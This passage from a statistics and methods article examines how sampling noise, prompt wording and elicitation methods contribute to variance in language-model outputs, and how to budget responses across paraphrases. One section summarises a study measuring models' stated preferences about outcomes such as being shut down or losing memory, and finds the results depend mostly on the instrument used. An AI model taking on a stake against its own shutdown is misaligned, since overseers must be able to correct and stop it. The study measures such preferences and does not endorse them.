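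Even 10 percent probably overstates the effect of paraphrasing, because most of the variations also change the request. The one labelled as a change of phrasing asks for ideas that "go beyond typical uses", and the one labelled as a change of order asks for surprising purposes. Those two had the highest average originality of the five. Another bans titles and colons. Only the version with spelling errors leaves the request intact, and it changed no model's average by more than 0.05 points, less than the typical standard deviation of about 0.09 between runs in one cell.

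The published confidence interval for the prompts' share treats the ten prompts as fixed. It is just over one point wide, but leaving out five prompts moved the share by about 26 points. The interval also treats the single task as fixed, and the effect of replacing the bottle with another object is unknown. Haase and colleagues cite earlier work in which the choice of object made little difference to creativity scores, but they tested only one object themselves.

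The within-cell share is also easy to misread because it describes variation in a score rather than the variety of the responses. The average response contained about 48 ideas, and averaging their scores removes most of the variation between them. Under the baseline prompt, the originality scores of GPT 5.1 and Gemma 3 27B were similarly stable, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.04, but 99.5 percent of GPT 5.1's ideas were unique, while Gemma repeated specific phrases in 64 percent of its outputs. Banning titles and colons barely changed average originality but lowered the proportion of unique ideas by 5.9 percentage points.

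For the number of ideas, the within-cell share of 33.70 percent mostly reflects three of the twelve models, and very little can be learned from it about the other nine. According to the published standard deviations, GPT 5.1 and two versions of Qwen 3 supplied about 93 percent of the within-cell variance. Under the baseline prompt, GPT 5.1 gave an average of 216 ideas, with a standard deviation of 132, while Gemini 3 Pro gave 13, with a standard deviation of about 3.

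### Wording effects that differ from case to case

A small share attributed to wording can also be misleading, because it may include only the shift shared by all models and topics. In *Where Does the Noise Come From?*, Żatuchin (2026) asked three models about twenty Central and Eastern European brands in eight languages, at temperature 0.3. A classifier then scored each response's sentiment towards the brand from −1 to 1. Żatuchin works for a company that sells measurements of how models describe brands.

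Most prompts ran once per combination of brand, language and model, but "Describe [Brand] in detail" and two paraphrases of it ran five times. These 7,173 repeated responses allow a separate estimate of sampling noise. The three prompts are also closer to true paraphrases than Haase and colleagues' ten. Sampling accounted for 34.8 percent of the variance, language for 32.0, model for 1.7 and wording for 0.3. Another 29.6 percent was attributed to a single term for the specific combination of brand, language, model and wording.

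The 0.3 percent covers only the wording effects shared across brands, languages and models. Effects that differ between them go into the combined term. A fuller statistical model separates out the brand-language interaction, which accounts for 8.6 percent, and leaves 22.3 percent in the combined term. For a given brand, language and model, the across-wording component could therefore be from 0.3 to about 23 percent of the total.

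*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* estimates such an interaction separately. In one analysis, three judge models rated the safety of 141 responses under several wordings of the judges' instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance of the average rating, the interaction of wording and judge for 12.4 percent, and wording alone for less than 0.5 percent. Rewording the instructions hardly changed the ratings overall, but it affected each judge's ratings differently.

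The large share of variance attributed to language in Żatuchin's study rests on a doubtful measure. The sentiment classifier, tuned on tweets, scored 91.9 percent of responses as exactly neutral, so a small minority of responses produced nearly all the variance. In a later revision, Żatuchin reports that the classifier gave negative scores to 591 of 1,620 English answers, but to only 77 of 11,313 answers in the other seven languages. Leaving out English removed 65 percent of the total variance. The models may have been more negative in English, or the classifier may have treated English differently, and Żatuchin acknowledges that the data can't show which.

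### Wording and sampling at different temperatures

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* gave twelve models ten survey questions about values such as trust, religion and national pride. For each model and question, it added the standard deviations due to sampling and wording, then divided the sum by the standard deviation of the models' average answers. The result exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 valid pairs of model and question. The paper concludes that noise in these pairs is larger than the differences between models that researchers want to interpret as cultural.

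The two figures come from different sampling settings. For the nine open-weight models, the wording figure comes from temperature 0 and the sampling figure from temperature 1. To see how much this can matter, suppose a model must answer either Lisbon or Prague, each a single token. At temperature 1, it picks Lisbon 60 percent of the time under one wording and 40 percent under another. The table shows how often two responses differ as the temperature falls, and how much of the difference between responses to different wordings is explained by the wording itself.

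| Temperature | Same wording ($W$) | Different wordings ($C$) | Across-wording share, $(C-W)/C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 51% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Each row is a correct split at its own temperature. But a study that takes the wording component (1.00) from the bottom row and the sampling component (0.48) from the top row will attribute 68 percent of their sum to wording, which isn't true at any single temperature.

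Measuring at temperature 0 can also cause the opposite error, understating the wording effect. If the two wordings give Lisbon probabilities of 90 and 55 percent, the model always answers Lisbon at temperature 0, so the wording effect disappears. At temperature 1, the effect would be 27 percent of $C$. In more than a dozen of the paper's pairs, all valid answers were identical across wordings at temperature 0 but varied across samples at temperature 1. For example, Phi3-Mini's ratings of whether abortion is justifiable, on a scale from 1 to 10, had a standard deviation of 0 across 30 wordings and 0.71 across ten samples.

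The three commercial models have a different problem because, according to the paper's description, they ran at their providers' default temperatures throughout. With one response per wording, their wording figure would then include sampling noise, and adding the sampling figure would count that noise twice. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the paper reports zero sampling noise on every question because Anthropic's interface has no seed parameter, which other providers offer to make random draws repeatable. Responses can still vary without a seed, and ten ordinary calls would have measured how much. Claude's answer about homosexuality differed from its reference answer under 25 of 29 alternative wordings, but without repeated samples, it is unclear how much of that is due to wording.

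The paper adds standard deviations instead of variances to get an upper bound on the noise, which raises the ratio further. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers about national pride, the two standard deviations are 0.48 and 0.50, and the standard deviation between models is 0.70. The published ratio is 1.41, but combining the two as variances gives about 0.99, just below the threshold.

The 30 variants also leave the survey questions unchanged. They alter only the system prompt, which tells the model to answer as "an average person" or "a world citizen", for example, in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. An accidental comparison suggests that the question's wording matters too. The paper first used a question about "the role of God" and later returned to the survey's original wording, "How important is God in your life?", and the median ratio for that question fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

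*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) avoids the temperature mismatch by sampling every answer at temperature 0.7. It measures how often two answers to the same question differ in correctness, first with the same wording and then with different wordings. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed 6.6 percent of the time with the same wording ($W = 0.066$) and 17.2 percent of the time with different wordings ($C = 0.172$). Wording therefore accounts for 62 percent of $C$.

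Different wordings led to more disagreement than repeated sampling did in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where the model got only about 1 percent of questions right, so its correctness had little room to vary. This is good evidence that wording can matter more than sampling, at least for correctness. Variation in the text itself could divide quite differently between wording and sampling, because two wrong answers count as the same here even if they have nothing in common.

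### Different methods of asking

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, changed much more than the wording. The study examined how models regard 15 outcomes that might matter to their welfare, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. It used five instruments, or methods of eliciting a preference. In the first, the model chose between two outcomes. In the next two, Hung offered the model points that came with an increasingly strong unwanted outcome, described in numbers or in words, and recorded when it stopped taking them. In the fourth, the model gave an exchange rate between outcomes, and in the fifth, it predicted its own choice. Hung ran every instrument five times on each of eight models at temperature 1.

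Variation between repeated runs accounted for 31.1 percent of the variance. Another 29.7 percent came from differences in how the instruments ranked the outcomes, which were the same for all models, and 17.9 percent came from outcomes that scored higher or lower under every instrument. Differences between models' preferences that held regardless of the instrument accounted for 2.7 percent, and differences between models that changed with the instrument accounted for 18.6 percent. So 87.6 percent of the variance that distinguishes the models' preferences depends on which instrument the researcher uses.

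That ratio would be above zero even if the instruments made no difference, because noise can make two instruments appear to disagree. To find out how far above zero, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which every instrument measured the same fixed preferences. The ratio averaged 0.278, and 95 percent of the simulated values were below 0.365. The highest was 0.442, about half the ratio in the real study. Like shuffling wording labels, the simulation shows what a method returns when there is no effect, but it also allows for some instruments being less precise than others.

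The result doesn't seem to depend on any single part of the data. The ratio stayed between 0.784 and 0.934 when any one instrument or any one model was left out, and it fell to 0.777 when four outcomes that suited one of the scales poorly were removed. Leaving out instruments and models was a useful check because Gemini answered exactly zero on 96 percent of the exchange-rate items, and Hung rescaled each model's scores within each instrument, which would magnify the few exceptions.

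The analysis covers only five of the eight models, because Claude, Hermes and Llama gave too many unusable answers. The rescaling sets each model's average score to zero within each instrument, so the study can't show whether one instrument gives higher scores overall. Hung didn't vary the wording within an instrument, so the 87.6 percent doesn't measure sensitivity to paraphrase. The correlations suggest that the differences between instruments come from the method of asking. Averaged over models, the rankings from choosing between outcomes and from predicting that choice correlated at 0.99, and those from the two points tasks correlated at 0.86. The choice rankings correlated at only 0.01 with one points task and −0.29 with the other.

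### Why the shares differ

The table collects the published shares. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* is missing because its standard deviations don't add up to a total. The second row is the rough recalculation with the baseline and the four minor variations.

| Study and outcome | Sampling | Prompt, shared effect | Prompt, interactions | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haase and colleagues, originality | 11% | 36% | 12% | 41% |
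| the same, five prompts only | 18% | 10% | 6% | 67% |
| the same, number of ideas | 34% | 4% | 11% | 51% |
| Żatuchin, sentiment | 35% | 0.3% | up to 30% | 2% |
| Hung, preferences (instruments, not wordings) | 31% | set to zero | 48% | set to zero |
| *Hidden Measurement Error*, average safety rating | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | 12% | 44% (judge) |
| the same, average exam accuracy | under 0.5% | 3%, with interactions | – | 7% |

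Unlike the other rows, the last two break down the error in an average over a whole benchmark, so the variance from each source has already been divided by the number of times the study sampled it. Suppose wording and sampling each contribute a variance of 1 to a single response. In a test with 200 questions, 4 wordings and 8 repeats, wording contributes 1/4 to the variance of the average, while sampling contributes 1/6,400. Wording therefore contributes 1,600 times as much as sampling to the variance of the average, even though the two contribute equally to the single response a user reads. This is why sampling contributes almost nothing in the safety analysis, although the paper describes it as a large component for individual items.

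The same distinction helps explain how two very different figures for the effect of prompt wording could both be correct for the same model. The 2.7 percent that *Hidden Measurement Error* gives for prompt wording on MMLU concerns average accuracy. The paper also cites *Brittlebench* as finding that rewording explains nearly half of the variance in performance. *Brittlebench* analyses individual right or wrong answers and estimates the effect of rewording separately for each question. Its prompt component therefore includes shifts that cancel out across questions. It also includes the run-to-run noise mentioned earlier.

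Even with a common total, the share of variance due to prompts depends heavily on the outcome measured. In the same 12,000 responses, prompts account for 36 percent of the variance in originality but 4 percent of the variance in the number of ideas. Every row in the table also concerns a score or a count, so none of these percentages can replace $C-W$ computed from the responses themselves.

The breadth of the prompt set can matter just as much, as the first two rows show. Temperature also affects the sampling column. In the example at the start, where three tokens had probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, two draws differ 54 percent of the time at temperature 1 but only 17 percent at the 0.3 that Żatuchin used. At a higher temperature, sampling would probably have accounted for a larger share of the sentiment variance. Haase and colleagues ran their models at different default settings,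 so their model component includes differences in temperature.

The model column depends heavily on which models a study includes. Żatuchin used only three, one of which searched the web before answering, so the 2 percent is a very uncertain estimate for models in general. Haase and colleagues' twelve models give a better estimate, but one unusual model can still dominate it. Leaving out Gemini 3 Pro would roughly halve the variance between the models' average originality scores. The prompts' share of the total variance would then be larger, even though the remaining models would be no more sensitive to prompts.

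## Deciding how many samples and how many paraphrases

A researcher who can collect 200 responses to a question could collect them all with one wording, ten with each of 20 wordings, or one with each of 200. The best choice depends on what she wants to estimate. The table gives the standard error, or typical size of the error, of three estimates when sampling contributes a variance of 4 to a numerical response and wording contributes 1. It assumes normal distributions and the same sampling variance under every wording.

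| Wordings × responses to each | Average response | Within-prompt variance (true value 4) | Across-wording component (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 200 | 1.01 | 0.40 | no estimate |
| 5 × 40 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| 20 × 10 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 50 × 4 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 100 × 2 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 200 × 1 | 0.16 | no estimate | no estimate |

In this example, using more wordings always improves the estimate of the average response. The split of responses among wordings has little effect on the precision of the within-prompt variance estimate until there are only a few responses per wording, but this holds only because every wording in the example has the same variance. Of these designs, the one with four responses per wording gives the best estimate of the across-wording component.

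### Averages over wordings

For an average over $K$ wordings with $n$ responses to each, the error variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}}{Kn}$$

The average within-prompt spread follows roughly the same formula. Here the first variance reflects differences in the true spread between wordings, and the second reflects the error in measuring each spread.

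Suppose a wording costs $c_w$ to write and screen, and a response costs $c_s$. A budget $B$ then pays for $K = B/(c_w + n c_s)$ wordings. Substituting this into the error variance gives

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{wording}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}}{n}\right)(c_w + n c_s)$$

which is smallest at

$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_w}{c_s} \times \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}}$$

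Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, with coding problems in place of wordings. If a wording costs as much as a response and the sampling variance is four times the wording variance, the optimal number of responses per wording is $n^* = \sqrt{1 \times 4} = 2$. On the same budget, using one or four responses per wording instead of two would raise the error variance by only 11 percent, but using ten would raise it by 71 percent.

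*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows that the best $n$, the number of responses per wording, is 1 when the total number of responses is fixed and new prompts are unlimited and take no effort to obtain. But separating the effects of sampling and wording takes at least two responses per wording.

In most studies, screening a wording takes far more work than collecting a response, because someone has to read the wording. If it takes as much work as collecting 100 responses, a variance ratio of 4 gives $n^* = 20$ responses per wording. Haase and colleagues' originality scores have much less sampling noise. With the same ratio of work, their variance shares imply about 5 responses per prompt when all ten prompts are included and 11 when only the baseline and its four minor variations are, whereas they collected 100. If their ten prompts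 were random draws from a larger population, cutting the number of responses per prompt from 100 to 5 would raise the standard error of a model's average by only about 2 percent, although the extra responses help to describe individual cells.

A rough estimate of the cost ratio is enough. Zhou and colleagues ran each coding problem five times, which is optimal by their estimates if a new problem costs 73 to 88 times as much as a response. If problems cost ten times that much, five runs would make the confidence interval 1.3 percent wider than the best design would. If they cost a tenth as much, the interval would be 9 percent wider.

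The wording term shrinks faster when the population of wordings is small. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives the correction for a benchmark with a fixed set of questions. If a study samples $M$ of $N$ questions, the term for differences between questions is multiplied by $1 - M/N$. The same correction applies to the 60 rule-generated wordings described earlier, so sampling ten of them reduces the wording term by a sixth, and running all 60 removes it.

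### Why more responses can't replace wordings

As $n$ grows, the sampling term approaches zero, but the wording term stays at $\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}/K$. Drawing more responses per wording can therefore reduce the error variance by a factor of at most $1 + \sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}/\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}$, compared with drawing one response per wording.

Zhou and colleagues measured this ceiling for coding problems, using 16 models, 99 problems, two prompts and five runs of each combination. Unlimited repetition could narrow the confidence interval by at most 14 percent for the median model and 23 percent for the most variable one. On about four-fifths of the problems, the models either succeeded every time or failed every time, so there was little random variation to average away. They mostly ran at temperature 0.3, and a higher temperature would probably raise the ceiling.

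Studies that treat the method of asking as a sample find similar limits. Many report a *generalizability coefficient*, the share of the variance in a set of averages that reflects real differences between the things measured. It runs from 0 to 1, and 0.80 is a common target. In an analysis that *GYROval* (2026) cites, increasing the repeats from 1 to 20 raised the coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. With five instruments, Hung found a coefficient of 0.348 for a model's ranking of 15 outcomes, and estimated that reaching 0.80 would take about 38.

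Collecting more data with one wording can also make a confidence interval less reliable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* simulates this with comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Language models acted as judges, and the quantity to estimate was the average result over three judges and five wordings of the instructions. With one judge and one wording, nominal 95 percent intervals contained that average only 78 percent of the time at 2,000 comparisons, and more often at 100. The extra comparisons narrowed the interval around the result for that one judge and wording, which differed from the overall average.

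### Questions are a further level

For a claim about travel advice in general, the study also has to sample questions. With $Q$ questions, $K$ different wordings of each and $n$ responses to each wording, the error variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{Q} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{QK} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}}{QKn}$$

More questions reduce all three terms, while more responses reduce only the last. The formula assumes that each question has its own independent wordings. If every question uses the same $K$ templates, any shift that a template causes across all questions adds a term equal to the variance of that shift divided by $K$, and more questions don't reduce this term.

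*Hidden Measurement Error* compares three ways of using the same number of calls on MMLU. The first asks each question three times with one wording, the second asks each question once with one wording, and the third uses a pilot to decide what to add. The first design's error was 1.6 to 2.4 times the third's. The second design's error stopped falling when it ran out of questions. The third also began by adding questions, but it added wordings once it had used them all, and with large numbers of calls its error was about half the second's.

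In the paper's safety analysis, using three wordings and three judges without repetition lowered the projected standard error by 49 percent compared with one wording and one judge, at nine times the cost. Five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions would have cost 120 times as much as the simplest design but lowered the standard error by only another 5 percent. Much of the first reduction came from adding judges, so it doesn't show how much extra wordings would help on their own.

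A study doesn't have to put every question in every wording. *GYROval* describes a method called PromptEval, which spreads calls over many templates and uses a statistical model to estimate the results it didn't collect. On MMLU, it recovered the distribution of scores over 100 templates with as many calls as two ordinary single-template evaluations. That result concerns accuracy, so it doesn't show that the same approach would work for measuring how much response texts vary.

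### How precisely a study can measure the wording component

The average response can be fairly accurate with ten wordings, but a variance estimated from ten averages is very uncertain. When sampling noise is small and the wordings' averages follow a normal distribution, a 95 percent interval for the wording variance runs from

$$\frac{K-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}\,\hat\sigma^2_{\text{wording}} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{K-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}\,\hat\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}$$

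where the denominators are percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom.

| Wordings | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.47 to 3.3 |
| 30 | 0.63 to 1.8 |

With five wordings, an estimate of 0.06 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.02 to 0.50. Collecting more responses to the same wordings can't narrow this range, because the calculation already assumes that the study has measured each wording's average almost perfectly.

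Embeddings can give narrower intervals than these. If the wordings' averages vary equally along three independent directions, five wordings give 12 degrees of freedom instead of 4, and the interval runs from 0.51 to 2.7 times the estimate. Averaging over questions also narrows the interval. If the component is the same for every question, twenty questions with five wordings each give 80 degrees of freedom and an interval of 0.75 to 1.4 times the estimate. In practice the component will differ between questions, so the interval should come from resampling questions, as described earlier. A study of a single question needs 30 or more wordings for even moderate precision.

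The best number of responses per wording is also higher than for an average. The estimate of the component subtracts sampling noise from the variance of the wordings' averages, and that subtraction is unreliable when the noise is large. If $r$ is the ratio of sampling variance to wording variance and $c$ is the cost of a wording divided by the cost of a response, minimising the approximate error gives

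$$n^*_{\text{component}} = \tfrac12\left(r + \sqrt{r^2 + 8rc}\right)$$

If new wordings cost nothing, the best number of responses per wording is $r$, which is why four did best in the first table. If a new wording costs the same as a response and the ratio is 4, the best number is between 5 and 6, compared with 2 for estimating the average. A model that is barely sensitive to wording has a high ratio, so showing that its wording component is small takes many responses per wording.

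### ReliableEval

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) describes how to choose the number of prompt variations in a benchmark. The researcher first sets an acceptable error and a probability of exceeding it, with suggested values of 0.01 (one percentage point of accuracy) and 0.1. She then defines the permitted variations and runs a reference model on many of them (100 in the paper). She draws many subsets of each size and compares each subset's mean score and variance with those of all 100. The required number is the smallest size at which the 95th percentile of these differences is within the acceptable error. She then draws that many variations at random and runs every model on them.

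Lior and colleagues tested five models on three benchmarks and found that the number of prompt variations needed depended on both. Their published score variances across prompt variations range from less than 0.0001 to 0.0051, so the standard deviation for the most sensitive combination of model and benchmark is about seven percentage points. By a normal approximation, estimating the mean score to within one percentage point with 90 percent probability takes about 3 variations at a variance of 0.0001 and about 138 at 0.0051.

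The procedure treats the 100 variations as the whole population, so a subset that contains all of them has no error, and the procedure could never return 138. For a variance of 0.0051, it would return about 67. A result close to the size of the reference run is therefore a sign that the reference run was too small.

The procedure also does little to ensure a precise estimate of the wording effect. It applies the same margin of 0.01 to the variance, but the largest variance in the paper is 0.0051, so an estimate of zero would be within the margin for every model. ReliableEval is useful for estimating a benchmark's mean score, but estimating the across-wording component requires a margin much smaller than that component.

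The prompt variations also go beyond paraphrases. Lior and colleagues changed the order, labels and separators of the answer choices, and on one benchmark they changed the worked examples in the prompt and the evaluation questions. They ran GPT-4o at temperature 1, so its variance includes some sampling noise.

Running the reference model cost $420, compared with $60 to $100 for each commercial model. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model from the same family, needed at least as many variations as the 70-billion-parameter reference model, which suggests that a cheap model can provide a safe estimate of how many variations are needed. But on one benchmark, the largest variance among the five models was 17 times the smallest, so a number that is ample for the reference model may be far too small for another.

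### Telling prompts apart

Sometimes the aim is to find out which prompts differ, and then the number of responses to each one matters much more. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, uses a *decision study*, which takes variance components from existing data and predicts the reliability of other designs. The generalizability coefficient for averages of $n$ responses is

$$G(n) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{cell}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{cell}} + \sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}/n}$$

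where $\sigma^2_{\text{cell}}$ is the variance of the cells' true averages. Setting $G$ to 0.80 gives $n = 4\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}/\sigma^2_{\text{cell}}$.

Żatuchin applied this to the number of brands that models named in their responses. In one dataset, three models answered 250 different questions five times each. The number of brands differed so much between questions that one or two responses per question were enough, and $G$ with five responses was 0.96. In another, Gemini answered five versions of a question about Valentine's gifts, each with a different recipient, such as a husband or a girlfriend. With five responses per version, $G$ was only 0.27, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.52. The formula estimates that 56 responses per version are needed, with a lower bound of 19 and no upper bound, because the true average number of brands may not differ between versions at all.

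Żatuchin therefore recommends a pilot of about ten responses per prompt instead of a fixed number for every study. The first version of his paper gave fixed numbers based on synthetic data, but he withdrew them in the current version. All of the paper's brand datasets came from his own group, but he also tested the method on three datasets collected by others, including political questionnaires given to chatbots. The reliability predicted from the first ten runs was within 0.05 of the observed value in 37 of 39 cases.

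For paraphrases, a target for $G$ can be the wrong goal, because if rewording has no effect, the cells' true averages are identical and no number of responses will bring $G$ to 0.80. A researcher who keeps sampling until the paraphrases look reliably different is assuming that wording matters. The size of the paraphrase component and its interval are informative whether or not it does.

A study that ranks many cells reliably may still fail to detect a difference between two particular prompts. In Żatuchin's simulations of one model and two prompts, a standard rank test with five responses per prompt detected a large difference in brand counts only 15 to 19 percent of the time. Detecting a large difference 80 percent of the time took 15 to 25 responses per prompt, and a medium difference took 30 or more.

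Comparing spreads takes more data than comparing averages. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and one prompt's scores have a variance 30 percent higher than another's. With ten responses to each prompt, the more varied prompt will have the higher observed variance only about 65 percent of the time. Raising this to 95 percent takes about 160 responses to each. Comparisons using embeddings may need fewer responses, because embeddings measure variation in several directions at once, but a pilot is needed to find out how many.

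Published sample sizes for easier tasks can therefore be misleading. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses models in place of human participants to rank methods of explaining AI decisions. On average, 100 samples reproduced 93.4 percent of the pairwise orderings in the full data, and 300 reproduced 96.7 percent. Both figures come from resampling the same data that produced the full ranking, so agreement with a new study would probably be lower. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) needs only the majority label for each prompt. With a small Llama model, three responses gave the same majority label as 20 for 95 percent of prompts, and a single response matched it for 92.5 percent. Three responses may be enough to tell whether a model usually refuses, but they show little about how varied its answers are.

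### Rare responses

If a response has a 1 percent chance of appearing each time, the chance of missing it in $n$ responses is $0.99^n$, so it takes about 300 responses to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If a response doesn't appear in $n$ responses, its probability is below about $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence. Estimating a 1 percent rate to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 responses.

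These figures apply to one wording, or to wordings that all give the response the same probability. Suppose instead that the response appears 10 percent of the time under one wording in ten and never under the others. Its overall rate is still 1 percent, but the chance of finding it depends on how the researcher divides the 300 responses among wordings.

| Wordings × responses to each | 1% under every wording | 10% under one wording in ten |
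|---|---|---|
| 1 × 300 | 95% | 10% |
| 10 × 30 | 95% | 63% |
| 30 × 10 | 95% | 87% |
| 300 × 1 | 95% | 95% |

If the researcher uses only one wording, there is a 90 percent chance that it never produces the response, in which case more sampling won't help. Reif and colleagues' interviewee, who had people run prompts hundreds of times to find rare behaviours, could find the first kind this way but would probably have missed the second. When the total number of responses is fixed, using more wordings never lowers the chance of seeing the response, so the only reason to repeat wordings in such a search is to save the effort of writing new ones.

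*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates of how often a model fails on a prompt stabilise after about 20 to 50 samples. Beyond that point, further samples improve the estimates less, but the estimates can still be imprecise. With 50 samples, the estimate of a 10 percent failure rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and there is a 60 percent chance of seeing no failures if the true rate is 1 percent.

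Some failures are so rare that a sample of practical size is unlikely to contain any. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tests models on mathematical problems generated from templates and reports results only for model-template pairs with enough observed failures. It notes that the true failure rate of the omitted pairs may not be zero. Reporting the $3/n$ bound for these pairs would at least show how high the rate could be.

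### A pilot and a worked budget

The allocation formulas require variances that nobody knows before collecting data, so a study should start with a pilot. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate a model's average across-wording component, $C - W$, over questions about travel, with a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 0.01. A question costs $2 to write, a screened wording costs 50 cents, and a response with its embedding costs 1 cent.

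She begins with a $55 pilot of ten questions, with five wordings of each question and 20 responses to each wording, and computes $C - W$ for each question. She then repeats the calculation on random subsets of the pilot, such as three of the five wordings, to see how cheaper designs would have performed. If $s$ is the standard deviation of $C - W$ across questions for a given design, she needs about $(1.96\,s/0.01)^2$ questions. The standard deviations below are invented.

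| Wordings × responses | Cost per question | Standard deviation | Questions needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 20 | $4.10 | 0.058 | 130 | $533 |
| 5 × 5 | $4.75 | 0.059 | 134 | $637 |
| 5 × 10 | $5.00 | 0.050 | 97 | $485 |
| 5 × 20 | $5.50 | 0.046 | 82 | $451 |

The pilot design is the cheapest, so she can keep the pilot's ten questions and add 72 more. Of the $451 total, $82 pays for the 8,200 responses and the rest pays for writing and screening. Generating only five responses per wording would have saved 75 cents per question but required another 52 questions.

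The estimate of 82 questions is uncertain because it relies on a standard deviation from only ten questions. By the chi-squared interval for ten values, the number she needs could be anywhere from about 40 to 270, so she needs a rule for when to stop. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends sampling until the estimate reaches a preset precision or the budget runs out. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) estimates the standard deviation from a first batch of runs, 64 in its examples, and uses it to calculate the total number of runs.

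She could combine the two by recalculating the interval after 40, 80 and 120 questions and stopping as soon as it is narrow enough. If the money runs out first, she reports the width she reached. Checking after every question would make her more likely to stop when the data happen to look less variable than they are. The rule must also depend only on the interval's width, because stopping as soon as the interval excluded zero would give her several chances to find a wording effect by luck.

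The researcher doesn't have to divide extra responses equally among the cells. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, send more queries to the items whose scores vary most, to reduce the largest error. Suppose two cells have sampling variances of 1 and 9, and the researcher can collect 100 responses. With 50 responses each, the standard errors of their averages are 0.14 and 0.42. With 10 and 90, both are 0.32. This helps when every cell's average matters. If the cells have unequal numbers of responses, she should calculate $C - W$ by averaging the pairs within each cell, or each pair of cells, before averaging across them. Otherwise, the wordings with the most responses would dominate the result.

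## Choosing what to compare the similarity with

With enough questions, wordings and responses, a study can establish that the average similarity between a model's responses is 0.82, give or take 0.01, but not whether 0.82 is high. If ten travel agents each recommend a different city for a weekend, their answers will still resemble one another, because all ten are in the same language and mention hotels, food and sights. To call responses homogeneous, a researcher needs a *reference level*, the similarity to expect without the claimed convergence. *Convergence* means that responses from different wordings, users or models are more alike than this level.

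The similarity figure also depends on the measure. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, human answers to the same prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.657 under one embedding model and 0.727 under another. The average was 0.133 when similarity was measured as the share of four-character sequences that two answers had in common. A threshold such as 0.8 chosen for one measure therefore can't be applied to another.

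### The Artificial Hivemind measurements

The dispute over *Artificial Hivemind* shows how much the reference level matters. Jiang and colleagues selected 26,070 open-ended queries from WildChat, then chose 100 of them that people had confirmed were open-ended. They drew 50 responses to each query from more than 70 models at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, and their main text covers 25 of the models. The paper received a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026), where the lead author is a PhD student.

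For each model and query, Jiang and colleagues averaged the similarity over all pairs of responses. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases and 0.9 in 44 percent. For pairs of different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. They also pooled the 1,250 responses that the 25 models gave to each query and picked out the 50 most similar to one another. These came from about 8 models on average.

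Newer models do not appear to be much less repetitive when measured by within-model similarity, although the prompts differ from the original ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 within their fifteen models, most of them released later, across twelve metaphor topics. The topic averages ranged from 0.741 for food to 0.854 for time.

The meaning of such an average is less clear, because very different sets of responses can produce it. An average of 0.805 could come from 50 variations on one metaphor, if every pair had that similarity. It could also come from 45 variations on one metaphor, with a similarity of 0.83 to one another, plus five entirely different metaphors with a similarity of 0.70 to every other response. A user who asks for several metaphors would find the second set more useful.

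### Responses to unrelated prompts

Jiang and colleagues compared these similarities only with those between randomly paired responses from the whole collection, which were between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this with responses to different prompts and found a median of 0.11. A similarity of 0.8 looks extraordinarily high compared with these values.

But one of these pairs might contain a blurb for an invented religion and an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen, which share no topic, vocabulary or format. Any two texts that answer the same question will be more alike than that, so similarity above this reference level shows only that the models stayed on topic.

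The unrelated pairs do help answer the narrower question of whether each model has a style that makes its responses similar whatever the topic. Two responses from one model to different prompts had a median similarity of 0.111, compared with 0.109 for responses from different models. Style alone therefore adds almost nothing to similarity when the topics differ. It could still add something when the topic is the same, for example if a model always opens a product description with the same kind of sentence.

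### Responses with different ideas

A more demanding reference level is the similarity between responses to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. These pairs share a language, a topic and an approximate length, but they don't repeat each other's content.

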